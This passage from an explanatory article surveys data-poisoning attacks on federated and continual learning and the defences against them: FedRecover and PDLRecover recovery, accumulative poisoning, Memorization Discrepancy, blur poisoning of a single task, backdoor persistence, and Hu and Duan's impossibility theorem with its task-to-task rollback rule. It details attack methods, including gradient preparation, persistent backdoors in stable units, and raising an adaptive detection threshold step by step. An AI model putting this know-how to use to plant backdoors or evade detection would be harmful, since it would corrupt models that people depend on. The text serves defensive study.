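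| FedRecover | 7% |

Reusing the stored updates fails because participants calculated them for a poisoned model. The 61% result shows that the exact rounds are not enough on their own, so the estimates must be reasonably good.

An operator with clean data could instead continue training the poisoned model on that data. This approach needed about 1,000 clean examples to match FedRecover, ten times as many as in FLTrust's root dataset, and it did much worse when the clean examples were distributed differently from the participants' data.

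FedRecover needs a lot of storage. The history took up to 200 GB in the experiments. The researchers estimate that a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds would require about 100 TB for ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Storage grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a thousand times larger would need about 100,000 TB. The saved updates are also a privacy risk if somebody later breaks into the server.

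### Recovery after drift or a mistaken exclusion

The estimates assume that each participant's data are the same in both training runs, which may not be true for a model that keeps learning. Suppose the hospital's data have changed since the original run in a way that raises its updates by 0.4. In the latest exact round, its update is then 0.3 above the stored one instead of 0.1 below. The server calculates H as if the change in the model had caused the whole difference, and gets −1.5. Its next estimate is 1.25, but the correct update would be 0.65 for the old data and 1.05 for the new. Cao and colleagues did not test this case. Frequent exact rounds would limit the damage, but an operator should probably not rely on a long history from participants whose data change quickly.

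In tests where the operator had wrongly removed up to half of the honest participants, FedRecover remained about as accurate as retraining without the same participants. It also coped with missed attackers, who could attack again in the exact rounds, except when it used plain averaging and at least 40% of the attackers had escaped detection.

This is reassuring about the estimates, but excluding an honest participant can still do harm. If the server has removed the only hospital that treats the new disease, the recovered model will not have learned about that disease, and neither will a model retrained from scratch without the hospital. This problem did not arise on MNIST because the remaining participants still had examples of every digit. An operator who is unsure about a participant should therefore quarantine its stored updates rather than delete them. If the participant turns out to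 be honest, the server can rerun the recovery with those updates included.

### Recovery without a central server

*PDLRecover* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to participants who exchange updates directly, with no server. The other participants could then read the saved history, so each one splits its updates into secret shares. For example, to share the number 5, a participant picks a random line that passes through 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives the others its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these are enough to find the line and recover the 5, but one alone is not. Participants can add the shares they hold, so the group can reconstruct the total of everyone's updates without anyone learning an individual one, unless enough participants collude.

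The first 25 rounds, every thirtieth round after that, and the last 25 rounds are exact. With 200 participants, up to 60 of them malicious, PDLRecover reached about 91% accuracy on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, compared with about 93% for retraining. On data from smartphone motion sensors, PDLRecover reached 92% and retraining reached 94%.

PDLRecover cut the running time by about a third on average, from 708 to 440 seconds on FashionMNIST and from 1,231 to 885 on the sensor data. FedRecover's 88% saving isn't directly comparable because it counts only the participants' work, not the server's estimates. PDLRecover has no server, so the participants have to calculate the estimates themselves and handle the secret shares.

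Storage could be the main obstacle, but Li and colleagues give no figure for it. Each participant keeps a share of every other participant's update from every round, and a share is as large as the update. So each participant would need roughly as much space as FedRecover's server, and phones do not have that much.

The experiments use a backdoor attack, but the study reports only overall accuracy, not how often the trigger still works after recovery. The trigger is supposed to make the model classify images as birds, but neither MNIST nor FashionMNIST has a bird category. For now, the evidence that this kind of recovery removes a backdoor comes from FedRecover.

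## Poisoned updates that look normal on arrival

Krum, FLTrust and Reject On Negative Impact test each update when it arrives. An attacker can get past such tests with updates that do no visible harm until a later one exploits them. The boiling frog attack did this only in part, because the network monitor missed more floods every week. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack on neural networks that leaves accuracy almost unchanged until one further update ruins the model.

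### Preparing the model for a later batch

To learn from a batch of examples, a neural network first calculates a gradient. This is a list of numbers, one per parameter, giving the direction in which the model's error on the batch (its loss) rises fastest. Training then moves the parameters a small step the other way. Write g_batch for the gradient on a training batch, g_test for the gradient on separate test data, and β for the size of the step. One step of training on the batch changes the test loss by about

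−β (g_test · g_batch)

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. In an honestly trained model the two gradients point roughly the same way, so the product is positive and the test loss falls.

The attacker wants the product to be negative for one particular batch, the trigger batch, so that learning from it makes the model worse. The attack has two stages:

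1. In the accumulative phase, he alters a series of batches before the model trains on them. He makes the gradient of each altered batch agree as closely as he can with g_clean + λ∇(g_test · g_trigger). Here g_clean is the gradient of the unaltered batch, and following it keeps the model accurate. The other term is the direction in which the product rises fastest. Training moves the opposite way, so the product falls a little with every batch. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims, and the attacker keeps any rise in test loss below a chosen limit.
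2. The model trains on the trigger batch, and its accuracy collapses.

Suppose g_test is (2, 1) and g_trigger is (1, 1). Their dot product is 3, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the test loss by about 0.3. The accumulative phase leaves the test loss unchanged but changes g_trigger to (−4, 1). The dot product is now −7, so the same size step raises the test loss by about 0.7.

Pang and colleagues tested this in a simulation of federated learning in which the attacker alters the participants' updates. They trained an image classifier with 20,000 clean updates on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 83.38% accuracy. After 1,000 altered updates, its accuracy was still 82.09%. One more update, from a trigger batch of ordinary, unaltered data, cut it to 27.66%. Without the 1,000 preparatory updates, a single poisoned update reduced accuracy only to 72.07%.

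The attack was much weaker when the attacker supplied images and could change each pixel only slightly. In that setting, the trigger batch lowered accuracy by about 12 points at most, and by about 6 when the attacker could alter only a tenth of the images in each batch.

The attacker also has to know the model's current parameters at every step and the contents of the trigger batch in advance. If he controls only some of the participants, he has to know what the others will send, so that his updates can make up the difference. These are strong assumptions, although a federated server does send its current parameters to every participant.

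Clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set limit, reduces the damage. Accuracy fell to 27.66% with a limit of 10. With a limit of 1 the final accuracy was 70%, and with 0.1 it was 81%. But clipping also slows training, so a tightly clipped model would probably adapt slowly to real drift.

An operator who tested every update on a copy of the model would notice the collapse before any user did, but he would wrongly blame the trigger batch. If he rejected that batch and kept the current model, the model would still carry the effects of 1,000 altered updates, and another ordinary batch might cause the same collapse. He would need to restore a checkpoint from before the accumulative phase.

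### Comparing today's model with an older one

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, use an older checkpoint to look for the altered examples themselves. The attacker tailors his changes to the current model, so they should affect an older copy differently. The researchers call their measure Memorization Discrepancy, and an operator would calculate it like this:

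1. The operator saves a checkpoint before untrusted data start to arrive.
2. He passes each new example through the checkpoint and through the current model. Each gives a probability for every class.
3. He measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the sum over all classes of p_old × ln(p_old / p_now).
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, he treats the example as suspect. The threshold for CIFAR-10 was 0.5 + 0.02m, where m is the number of the batch, because the discrepancy of clean data also rises as training goes on.

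Suppose there are two classes and the checkpoint gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for an image. If the current model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the discrepancy is 0.04, far below the threshold. If it gives 0.3 and 0.7, the discrepancy is 0.79, and the image becomes a suspect.

Zhu and colleagues adjust the pixels of suspect images instead of quarantining them. They make small changes that lower the model's loss, stop when the discrepancy falls below the threshold or the permitted steps run out, and then train on the result. The table compares final accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where accuracy before the stream began was 86.3% and 59.0%, respectively.

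| Training method | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.4% | 84.4% | 32.6% | 55.8% |
| Clipping | 75.1% | 86.2% | 43.8% | 60.2% |
| Adjusting every image | 75.3% | 77.2% | 44.4% | 49.5% |
| Adjusting suspect images only | 77.3% | 84.7% | 45.4% | 55.0% |

Adjusting only the suspect images gave the best result under attack, but it beat clipping by only about two points, and clipping did better without an attack. The measure's main advantage is over adjusting every image, which greatly reduces accuracy on clean data.

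In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an attacker who knew about the measure had to give up most of the sudden damage to stay hidden. They gave the attacker the model checkpoint and had him keep the discrepancy of his images low. His trigger batch then lowered an undefended model's accuracy by 5 points, compared with 30 when he ignored the measure.

However, the measure flags too many images to work as a quarantine filter. On streams with no poison at all, it flagged 28% of CIFAR-10 images and 24% of CIFAR-100 images. If 1% of incoming images were poisoned and it flagged all of them, only about 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned. That may be acceptable if flagged images only have some pixels slightly changed, but a person could not review so many.

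The age of the checkpoint also matters. In one type of network, poisoned images had a higher average discrepancy than clean ones at every interval tested. In another, VGG-11, their average was mostly lower unless the checkpoint was at least 28 epochs old (an epoch is one pass through the training data). An operator using VGG-11 who kept only newer checkpoints and looked for a higher average would usually have found the opposite.

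### Clean data from a new distribution

Drift alone could also produce a high discrepancy. To test this, Zhu and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its ten classes. As they went back to older checkpoints, the discrepancy grew more for poisoned images than for house numbers. They conclude that poisoned data is more sensitive to changes in the model than clean data from another source.

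This is encouraging, but the problem is harder for a model that keeps learning, because it trains on the new data. When the supermarket's delivery messages first arrive, last month's filter and the current one both give them a 95% chance of being spam, so the discrepancy is close to 0 and the messages get in. After a week of learning, the current filter gives the same kind of message a 20% chance, while the old one still gives 95%. The discrepancy is now 1.34, far above the CIFAR-10 threshold. So the measure would admit the first examples of a real change and start flagging later ones once the filter had learned from the first. Identical messages from a spammer would get the same scores, as in the earlier tests.

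Even without drift, the threshold is hard to maintain. In one run, the average discrepancy of clean CIFAR-10 data rose from 0.29 in the first batch to 0.78 in the eleventh, above the 0.72 given by the threshold formula for that batch. A newer checkpoint would lower the discrepancy, but it might already contain some of the poison, and it needs a new threshold. Using a later checkpoint with the old threshold reduced accuracy after the attack from 77% to 64%, and recalculating the threshold reversed the drop.

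Zhu and colleagues add that images as visibly different as house numbers are easier to clean up than subtle poison. But visibly different images may be the ones a model most needs to learn from if it has to follow drift.

### Poisoning one task without seeing the model

*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* reports that earlier attacks on continual learning usually required inside knowledge. PACOL, from 2023, assumes access to the model and to data from several tasks, and uses them to make the model forget what it learned earlier. BrainWash, from 2024, needs the data of only one task, but extracts information about earlier tasks from the trained model. In the same paper, Pawlak and colleagues ask what an attacker could do with one task's data and nothing else. The attacker might be one of several firms that supply training images,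 and have no idea when the operator will use them.

The attacker leaves the labels correct but damages the images with standard effects, such as blur, noise, low contrast, pixelation or heavy JPEG compression. The attacker damages either every class in the task or only half of them. Damaging only half gives the model a misleading shortcut. If a task contains cats and deer and only the cats are blurred, the model can learn to recognise blur instead of cats.

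The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. The model used Learning without Forgetting, a method that keeps no old examples but penalises changes in the model's answers for earlier tasks. These are the average accuracies at the end of all five tasks, with blur as the damage:

| Classes tested | No poison | Both classes of the task blurred | One class blurred |
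|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tasks | 62.3% | 59.1% | 43.8% |
| Poisoned task | 50.2% | 39.9% | 41.9% |
| Later tasks | 63.9% | 65.4% | 50.2% |
| All classes | 60.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |

Blurring one class did more harm than blurring both, and it harmed tasks the attacker had never seen. The same blurred images had almost no effect on the other eight classes when a model was trained on all ten together. The damage spread in the first case because the model trained on the poisoned task alone, with no clean images of other classes to correct it.

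A store of 2,000 old examples also prevented the damage to other tasks. That is a good reason to keep one, but the store in this test was certain to be clean because the attacker could poison only one task. In practice, some of the attacker's images could end up in the store.

The attack did very little when the blur was mild, and the attacker had to damage nearly all the images in the chosen classes. Damaging 80% of them was much less effective than damaging all of them. An operator could therefore make this attack much harder by mixing several suppliers' images within each class.

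Checking accuracy on the new task is a poor defence. Operators commonly test on a held-out part of the new data, so the test images also come from the attacker. The model recognises these blurred images reasonably well and fails only on clear ones. Trusted reference data have to come from another source.

### Detecting a poisoned task

To catch such tasks, Pawlak and colleagues use the checkpoint-and-rollback test mentioned earlier among the alternatives to Reject On Negative Impact. They present it in terms of task vectors, which are the differences between a model's parameters before and after it learns a task. Their published procedure actually compares activations, the outputs of the network's layers:

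1. The operator passes the task's images through the model before and after training on them, and averages the activations in each layer.
2. He measures the distance between the two averages in each layer and adds up the distances from the first layer to the last.
3. He draws a line from the first running total to the last and measures its angle. A steeper line means that the total grew faster.
4. He does the same for one early task that he believes is clean, repeating the training with different random starts. The results set the threshold for all later tasks.

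Suppose a network has three layers. A clean task shifts them by 1, 1 and 2, giving running totals of 1, 2 and 4. The line rises by 3 over two layers, at an angle of about 56 degrees. Another task shifts the layers by 1, 3 and 4, giving totals of 1, 4 and 8. Its angle is about 74 degrees, so the operator rejects it.

The test caught 80% of tasks with every class damaged and 60% of tasks with half the classes damaged when the threshold was the largest clean angle. A slightly lower threshold raised these rates to 85% and 70%. In the half-damaged experiment, both thresholds accepted 97.8% of clean tasks.

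At those rates, most flagged tasks are clean when poisoning is rare. If ten of 1,000 tasks are poisoned, a test that catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 2.2% of clean tasks would find seven poisoned tasks and raise about 22 false alarms. A model that automatically skipped every flagged task would lose about three clean tasks for each attack stopped. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because the reported percentages fit a test set of about 45 clean tasks, in which a single mistake is 2.2%.

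The clean tasks also did not include real drift in image quality. A dirty lens or a cheaper camera can produce the same blur as the attacker. If the model will keep receiving blurred images, it ought to learn from them. The operator can find out whether it will by asking about the camera, not by measuring the model's activations.

### Does later clean training remove a backdoor?

An operator who checks only average results on ordinary images can easily miss a backdoor, and may hope that later training will remove it. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, measured how long backdoors last. They trained classifiers on half of the CIFAR-10 or MNIST images, then updated them 15 times with images that drifted a little each time. They rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees at each update and shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 images. Without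 updates, a model's accuracy on the rotated digits would have fallen from 99% to 46%, so the updates were necessary with or without a backdoor.

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the attacker poisoned 10% of the data, either in the initial training or in the first update, and then stopped. They counted the later updates during which the trigger still worked at least half the time, to a maximum of 14. All three kinds of backdoor they tested faded gradually. Backdoors usually lasted longer if the attacker had planted them in the initial training, and more visible triggers outlasted subtle ones. Faster drift made the backdoors fade sooner, because the model had to change more to keep up.

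In the researchers' neural networks, how long a backdoor lasted rose with the share of poisoned data up to a point, then fell to zero. Their proof that more poison should make a backdoor last longer covers only a simple class of models, those with strongly convex loss functions.

The size of the training steps made the biggest difference. Most backdoors did not survive a single update when the schedule first raised the step size to a high value and then lowered it back to zero. Accuracy on normal images stayed at 99% for MNIST and 91% for CIFAR-10. Keeping the step size at the same high value throughout also removed the backdoors but cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60%.

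This precaution is promising and needs few extra resources when an operator's new data cover everything the model has to know, as they did in these tests. It is riskier for a model that learns separate tasks, because large steps may erase earlier tasks along with the backdoor. Methods that protect earlier tasks may also protect a backdoor.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) examined that second kind of model. The researchers planted three ordinary backdoors in the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks, in a model trained with Learning without Forgetting. All three failed after two or three new tasks. But some of the network's units hardly changed as it learned. Using a different method, A-GEM, which replays old examples, the researchers compared 200 units that were important for the first task with 200 chosen at random. Over four more tasks, the weights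 of the important units changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. Each task relied mostly on its own units, so training on later tasks did little to alter those of the first.

Guo and colleagues therefore designed backdoors that use the stable units. They report that these backdoors had consistently high success rates across six continual-learning methods and evaded two existing defences. The attacker needs more than poisoned data. He must either tamper with the code that calculates the training loss or control the whole training of one task. An operator who writes his own training code and trains every task himself is therefore less exposed than one who downloads code or outsources part of the training.

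According to both studies, ordinary backdoors usually fade, but the second shows that an operator cannot rely on this. Fading also makes a backdoor harder to find. Li and colleagues tested two scanners, Neural Cleanse and TABOR, that look for a small pattern that can change nearly every prediction. Both detected all three kinds of backdoor in newly poisoned models. After a single clean update, Neural Cleanse found none of them and TABOR found one. The scanners rely on a trigger working almost every time, and a partly faded one no longer does. Making the scanners more sensitive also caused false alarms on clean models.

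### How long to hold an update

None of these attacks becomes visible while a batch of data sits in storage, even for a week. The damage appears when the model trains on the suspect data and then on later updates, so the operator should measure quarantine by the number of later updates rather than days.

An operator could keep two copies of the model, one trained with the suspect update and one without, deploy the one without it, and train both on the same later data. In the single-task attack, a difference might appear as soon as both copies had learned the next task. An accumulative attack could take much longer to show. Its preparation lasted 1,000 updates in the federated test, which is about 17 hours for a model that updates every minute but nearly three years for one that updates daily. Few operators could hold back a legitimate update for three years, and training two copies takes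 roughly twice the compute.

The operator should scan the copy containing the suspect update for backdoors immediately, before later training weakens the signal. Holding the update for three further tasks would have outlasted the ordinary backdoors that Guo and colleagues tested, but they built their persistent backdoors to survive such a delay, and no fixed holding period is safe against those.

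A sensible compromise is to hold an update until it has passed an immediate scan, a check of its source and a comparison over at least one later task, and then admit it provisionally. The operator would keep the data and the checkpoint from before the update long after admitting it, in case they need to undo it. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification offers one rule for deciding when to roll back. If storage is short, thinning out the checkpoints is better than deleting all the old ones, because an attack that took 1,000 updates to prepare can be undone only from a checkpoint saved before the attack began.

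## A proof of what cannot be told apart, and a rollback rule

Researchers tested most of the defences described so far by attacking them. Such experiments can show that one defence fails, but not that every possible defence would. In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hu and Duan proved that some attacks defeat a whole family of continual-learning methods. For rarer attacks, they proposed a rule the operator can use to decide when to roll back.

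### A learner that resists change

The family is called regularisation-based learning. Tasks arrive one at a time, numbered from 1 to T. After each task the model discards the data and keeps only its parameters. When the next task arrives, the model looks for parameters that fit it well without moving far from the old ones. With a single parameter w and squared error, it minimises

½(w − y_t)² + ½H_t(w − w_{t−1})²

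Here y_t is the value that fits task t best on its own, w_{t−1} is the parameter before the task, and H_t is the strength of the penalty on change. The solution is a weighted average,

w_t = c·w_{t−1} + (1 − c)·y_t

with c = H_t/(1 + H_t). If the parameter is 4, the new task's best fit is 8 and the penalty is 3, then c is 0.75 and the parameter moves to 5. With no penalty it would jump to 8.

A neural network has many parameters, so H_t becomes a matrix that sets a separate penalty strength for each direction of change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method from 2017, puts the heaviest penalties on changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression* (2026) notes that several studies found a uniform penalty worked about as well.

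In the one-parameter example, setting H_t to t − 1 makes w_t the average of all the best fits so far. In *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved that, for linear models, well-chosen penalties reduce the error at the same rate as training on all the tasks' data together, even though the learner stores none of that data. With such penalties, the error converges to zero as tasks accumulate.

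*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) points out that an operator who keeps no old data can check accuracy only on the current task. Its attack alters the new task's data so that the model forgets a chosen earlier task, and the accuracy check does not reveal this.

### Three properties of an attack

Hu and Duan assume an attacker who knows the model's current parameters and the current data, but not future tasks. They describe an attack by the number of tasks he poisons (K), the average squared size of his changes (M), and whether the changes shift the data's mean. For example, adding 2 to every label shifts the mean, but adding random noise that averages zero does not.

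An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to T, as when the attacker poisons one task in ten for ever. It is infrequent if K stays below a fixed number however long learning goes on. An "unbounded" attack, in their sense, is one whose size M grows at least in proportion to T. Their results are:

| Attack | Does the error converge to zero? |
|---|---|
| Frequent, bounded, shifts the mean | No guarantee possible |
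| Frequent, unbounded, with or without a shift | No guarantee possible |
| Infrequent, unbounded, with or without a shift | Yes, with task-to-task verification |
| Frequent, bounded, no shift | Yes, and faster with the robust feature defence |

The two "yes" entries depend on further assumptions about the learning problem.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem states that there are learning problems in which no choice of penalties can guarantee convergence against the attacks in the first two rows. Hu and Duan prove it with the one-parameter learner. Suppose the true value is 5, each task's best fit is 5 plus some noise, and the attacker adds 2 to every task. The average error after T tasks is

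m_T = 2 + (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_T)(m₀ − 2)

where m₀ is the error at the start. If the product of the c's shrinks to zero, the error approaches 2 and the model learns 7. With c fixed at 0.5 and a start at 0, the parameter averages 3.5, then 5.25, then 6.13, and so on towards 7. If the penalties are so heavy that the product does not shrink to zero, the model never fully leaves its starting point, and it would be wrong even without an attack. Any penalty light enough to let the model learn the truth also lets it learn the poison.

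If the attacker instead adds noise of variance M to every task without shifting the mean, the learner does best to average all the tasks equally, which leaves a variance of M/T. With M fixed at 100, this variance falls from 1 after 100 tasks to 0.01 after 10,000. To keep it at 1 after 10,000 tasks, the attacker would have to raise M to 10,000. An operator can prevent this by discarding implausibly large values, so attacks that shift the mean are the more serious problem.

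Hu and Duan explain that when poison of that kind is frequent, it becomes statistically indistinguishable from legitimate shifts between tasks. In the example, poisoned tasks with a true value of 5 have exactly the same distribution as clean tasks with a true value of 7. This is the mixture argument with every example contaminated, so it applies to any method that sees only the tasks' data, with or without penalties.

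### What the theorem leaves open

In the proof, the attacker poisons every task, although the definition of a frequent attack also covers attacks on a smaller share of tasks. If he poisons only a tenth of the tasks, a learner that averages them all is wrong by a tenth of the shift, so adding 20 to those tasks does the same damage as adding 2 to every task. But a learner that took the median of the tasks' best fits would mostly ignore the poisoned tasks.

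Even the median would not remove all the error. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proves that an attacker can make samples from one distribution look exactly like samples from another by altering a share of them equal to the total variation distance between the two. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, altering 10% of the tasks can make a true value of 5 look like 5.25. A fixed share of poison therefore always leaves some error, but a small share may leave only a small error. Hu and Duan write in their abstract that "no defense succeeds" against frequent attacks of these kinds, which is a stronger claim than they prove.

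The theorem also doesn't cover information from outside the tasks. A few trusted readings near 5 would show that a model at 7 is wrong, and a provenance log might too, if it showed that all the tasks came from one new supplier. Hu and Duan do not study learners that replay old examples, which they leave to future work. Replay would not help in their example, because the attacker poisons every task from the start and the stored examples would be poisoned too. It could help if the operator had saved examples before the attack began.

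### Attack or correction?

If attacks are rare, the operator can try to find the poisoned tasks and undo them. Pawlak and colleagues call the change in the parameters, w_t − w_{t−1}, a task vector. A large task vector may come from a poisoned task that pulls the model away from the truth, or from a clean task that pulls it back after earlier attacks, so the operator cannot identify poisoned tasks by size alone. Hu and Duan call this the attribution dilemma.

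In the invented example below, c is 0.5, the true value is 5 and there is no noise. The operator does not intervene.

| Task | Best fit on its own | Parameter afterwards | Change | Task-to-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Poisoned | 8 | 6.5 | +1.5 | 3 |
| Poisoned | 9.5 | 8 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Poisoned | 11 | 9.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clean | 5 | 7.25 | −2.25 | 6 |
| Clean | 5 | 6.13 | −1.13 | 0 |

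An operator who rejected any change larger than 2 would accept all three poisoned tasks and reject the clean one that follows them.

### Task-to-task verification

The score in the last column is Hu and Duan's answer. It combines the two latest changes so that the effect of everything before them cancels. With one parameter and a constant c, it is

d_t = |(w_t − w_{t−1}) − c(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2})| / (1 − c)

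For the first clean task after the attack, this gives |−2.25 − 0.5 × 1.5| / 0.5 = 6. When the learner's formula is substituted into the score, the old parameter w_{t−2} cancels, leaving |y_t − y_{t−1}|. The score is therefore the gap between the best fits of the last two tasks, and the operator can calculate it from saved parameters without keeping any old data. The last clean task in the table scores 0 even though the model is still recovering.

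With many parameters, one task may carry information about a direction that the other does not. The full score uses matrices to compare the two tasks only in the directions they share. The procedure goes like this:

1. The operator trains the model on the new task, keeping the parameters from before each of the last two tasks.
2. He calculates the score from the last two changes.
3. He compares it with the average of recent scores. In the experiments the limit was 2.5 times the average of the previous five.
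4. If the score reaches the limit, he restores the parameters from two tasks earlier and discards both tasks. Otherwise he continues with the new parameters.

He discards both because a high score does not show which of the two tasks the attacker poisoned. Suppose the scores for tasks 2 to 6 were 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.8. The next three tasks might go as follows:

| Task | Score | Average of previous five | Limit | Decision |
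|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 2.50 | Accept |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 2.65 | Accept |
| 9 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | Restore the parameters saved after task 7 |

If only task 9 was poisoned, the operator has lost one clean task. That is far less than they would lose by returning to a checkpoint from months earlier, provided they detect the attack at once.

Because the limit follows recent scores, an attacker can raise it gradually, as in the boiling frog attack. If each score is 40% higher than the last, none of them reaches 2.5 times the average of the five before it. After ten poisoned tasks, the score would be 29 times its normal level and would not have triggered a rollback. Even one detected attack can make the next one harder to detect if the operator leaves its score in the average. In the example, including the 4.0 would raise the next limit from 2.50 to 4.05.

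The full method also needs a lot of storage, about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, mainly for the penalty matrices and a matrix of how sharply the error curves in each direction. For a million parameters, that is three trillion numbers, or about 12 terabytes. Keeping only the diagonal of each matrix reduces this to a few million numbers but makes the method somewhat less accurate.

### How much damage can remain

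For their proof, Hu and Duan replace the moving limit with one calculated from the noise in clean data. In the one-parameter case it is

θ = √(2σ²T/ε)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in a task's best fit, and ε is the chance of a false alarm that the operator will accept over the whole run. With σ = 1, 100 tasks and ε = 0.05, the limit is 63, although the difference between two clean tasks has a standard deviation of only 1.4. The limit is so high because the formula assumes nothing about the shape of the noise. If the operator knew that the noise followed a bell curve, a limit of about 5 would be enough.

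With the general limit, the model's expected squared error after T tasks is at most of the order of

K²/(εT)

This bound follows from how far an attack can shift one task's best fit while staying below the limit, which is roughly σ√(T/ε). The learner averages all T tasks, so this shift moves the final parameter by about σ/√(εT). If K such attacks push in the same direction, they move it K times as far, and squaring gives K²σ²/(εT). Ordinary noise adds further error, which also shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

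With ten poisoned tasks, the bound is therefore ten times smaller after 10,000 tasks than after 1,000. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks quadruples the bound, and halving the accepted chance of a false alarm doubles it. If K is always a tenth of T, then K²/T grows with T and the bound provides no guarantee, which is consistent with the theorem.

The guarantee holds for linear models when the attacker changes only labels. It also requires a fixed share of the tasks to carry information about every parameter. Hu and Duan argue that the linear case is still useful, because very wide neural networks behave approximately like linear models and many systems train only a final linear layer on top of a pretrained network.

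### When the true rule changes

A more serious limitation is the assumption that every task has the same true parameters. This allows input drift but excludes concept drift, which is the hardest kind of change to tell from poisoned labels.

Without concept drift, the best fits of clean tasks differ only by noise, so a very high score is good evidence of an attack. Suppose instead that the true value changes permanently from 5 to 9 at task 60. The score is about 4, the same as if an attacker had added 4 to the labels, so the operator restores the parameters from after task 58 and throws away the first evidence of the real change.

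If he compares task 61 with the last task he accepted, the score is 4 again, and he may go on rejecting correct tasks, as Reject On Negative Impact did with the delivery messages. If he accepts task 61 without a comparison and then compares task 62 with it, the score is close to 0 and the model begins to learn the new value. The published procedure appears to work the second way, since it discards the saved parameters needed to score the next task. If so, the model would also learn poison that an attacker repeats over several tasks.

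The learner in the proof would also adapt slowly to a real change because it gives every task equal weight, like the centroid detector that keeps all its readings. After 100 tasks at 5 and another 100 at 9, its parameter is only 7. With c fixed at 0.9, it would close half the gap between 5 and 9 in about seven tasks. But the error would no longer converge to zero, because the noise would always leave a variance of about 5% of a single task's.

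Other theory allows for real change. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, studied a series of readings whose average jumps at unknown times, while an attacker replaces each reading with probability up to a. If the stretches between jumps are long, the difficulty depends on the size of the jump relative to σ√a, where σ is the spread of the clean readings. No method can reliably locate jumps well below that level, because the attacker can hide them. Li and Yu's method can reliably locate jumps well above it, although their guarantee requires that the attacker control less than a quarter of the readings. If a is 4%, σ√a is 0.2σ, so even fairly small real changes may be detectable.

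They illustrated this with daily air-pollution readings from Beijing between 2017 and 2021. An existing robust method found two changes in the original series. After they altered some readings to fake a change on 17 January 2020, that method found only the fake one. A version of their own method found the same two changes both times.

The result is encouraging, but it applies to a single series of numbers in which most readings are uncorrupted at any given time. Hu and Duan's attacker can alter everything in a task. An operator could come closer to meeting Li and Yu's conditions by drawing each task's data from several independent suppliers, so that no attacker controls more than a small part of any one task.

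### Small amounts of noise in every task

Rolling back is useless if the attacker poisons nearly every task, because the operator would discard nearly everything. For frequent but bounded attacks that do not shift the mean, Hu and Duan propose the robust feature defence, which changes the penalties instead of rejecting tasks.

Averaging would eventually remove random noise, but an attacker can slow this by putting all the noise in the directions where the model is most sensitive. Before each update, the defence works out the worst such attack. It then raises the penalties on the most sensitive directions until the attacker gains nothing by choosing one of them over another.

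Take two parameters, each with a squared error of 1 before the update. The new task carries nine times as much information about the second as about the first. Ordinary noise has a variance of 1, and the attacker can add a variance of 10. The penalties that are best without an attack move the first parameter 50% of the way to the task's best fit and the second 90%. The robust penalties move them 18% and 55%. Hu and Duan's formulas give these total squared errors after the update:

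| Penalties | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attack | 0.60 | 3.10 |
| Robust | 0.94 | 1.27 |

With the ordinary penalties, the attack leaves the model worse than the 2.00 it started from. The robust penalties let the model improve despite the attack, but they slow its learning when nobody is attacking. They would also slow a model that has to follow real drift, since they work by making the parameters harder to move.

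### Tests on images

Hu and Duan tested task-to-task verification on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tested the robust feature defence on CIFAR-100 and simulated data. They shuffled the 50,000 training images in each CIFAR set and divided them into 100 tasks of 500. For CIFAR-100, they used a large pretrained network to turn each image into 768 features and trained only a linear classifier on these features. For CIFAR-10, they trained a smaller network from scratch.

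To test task-to-task verification, they poisoned ten tasks chosen at random. The score rose sharply at each attack, and the method detected all ten on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed so stable that it gave little sign of an attack. Accuracy varied more on CIFAR-10, probably because that network had no pretrained features. With the defence, accuracy on CIFAR-100 remained close to that of an unattacked model.

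These attacks were easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, the attacker added 10 to each of the 768 features, so comparing the average features of successive tasks would have revealed it. The attack also changed inputs, while the guarantee covers only changed labels. When the score reached the limit, the researchers discarded only the current task, although their procedure requires discarding the last two. Because the tasks were random samples of one dataset, they contained no drift, so the experiment does not show how often the method would reject a real change.

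The researchers compared EWC with iCaRL, a method from 2017 that stores a few representative examples of each class and mixes them into later training. They ran iCaRL without any penalty on changes to the parameters. Which of the two did better depended on the attack:

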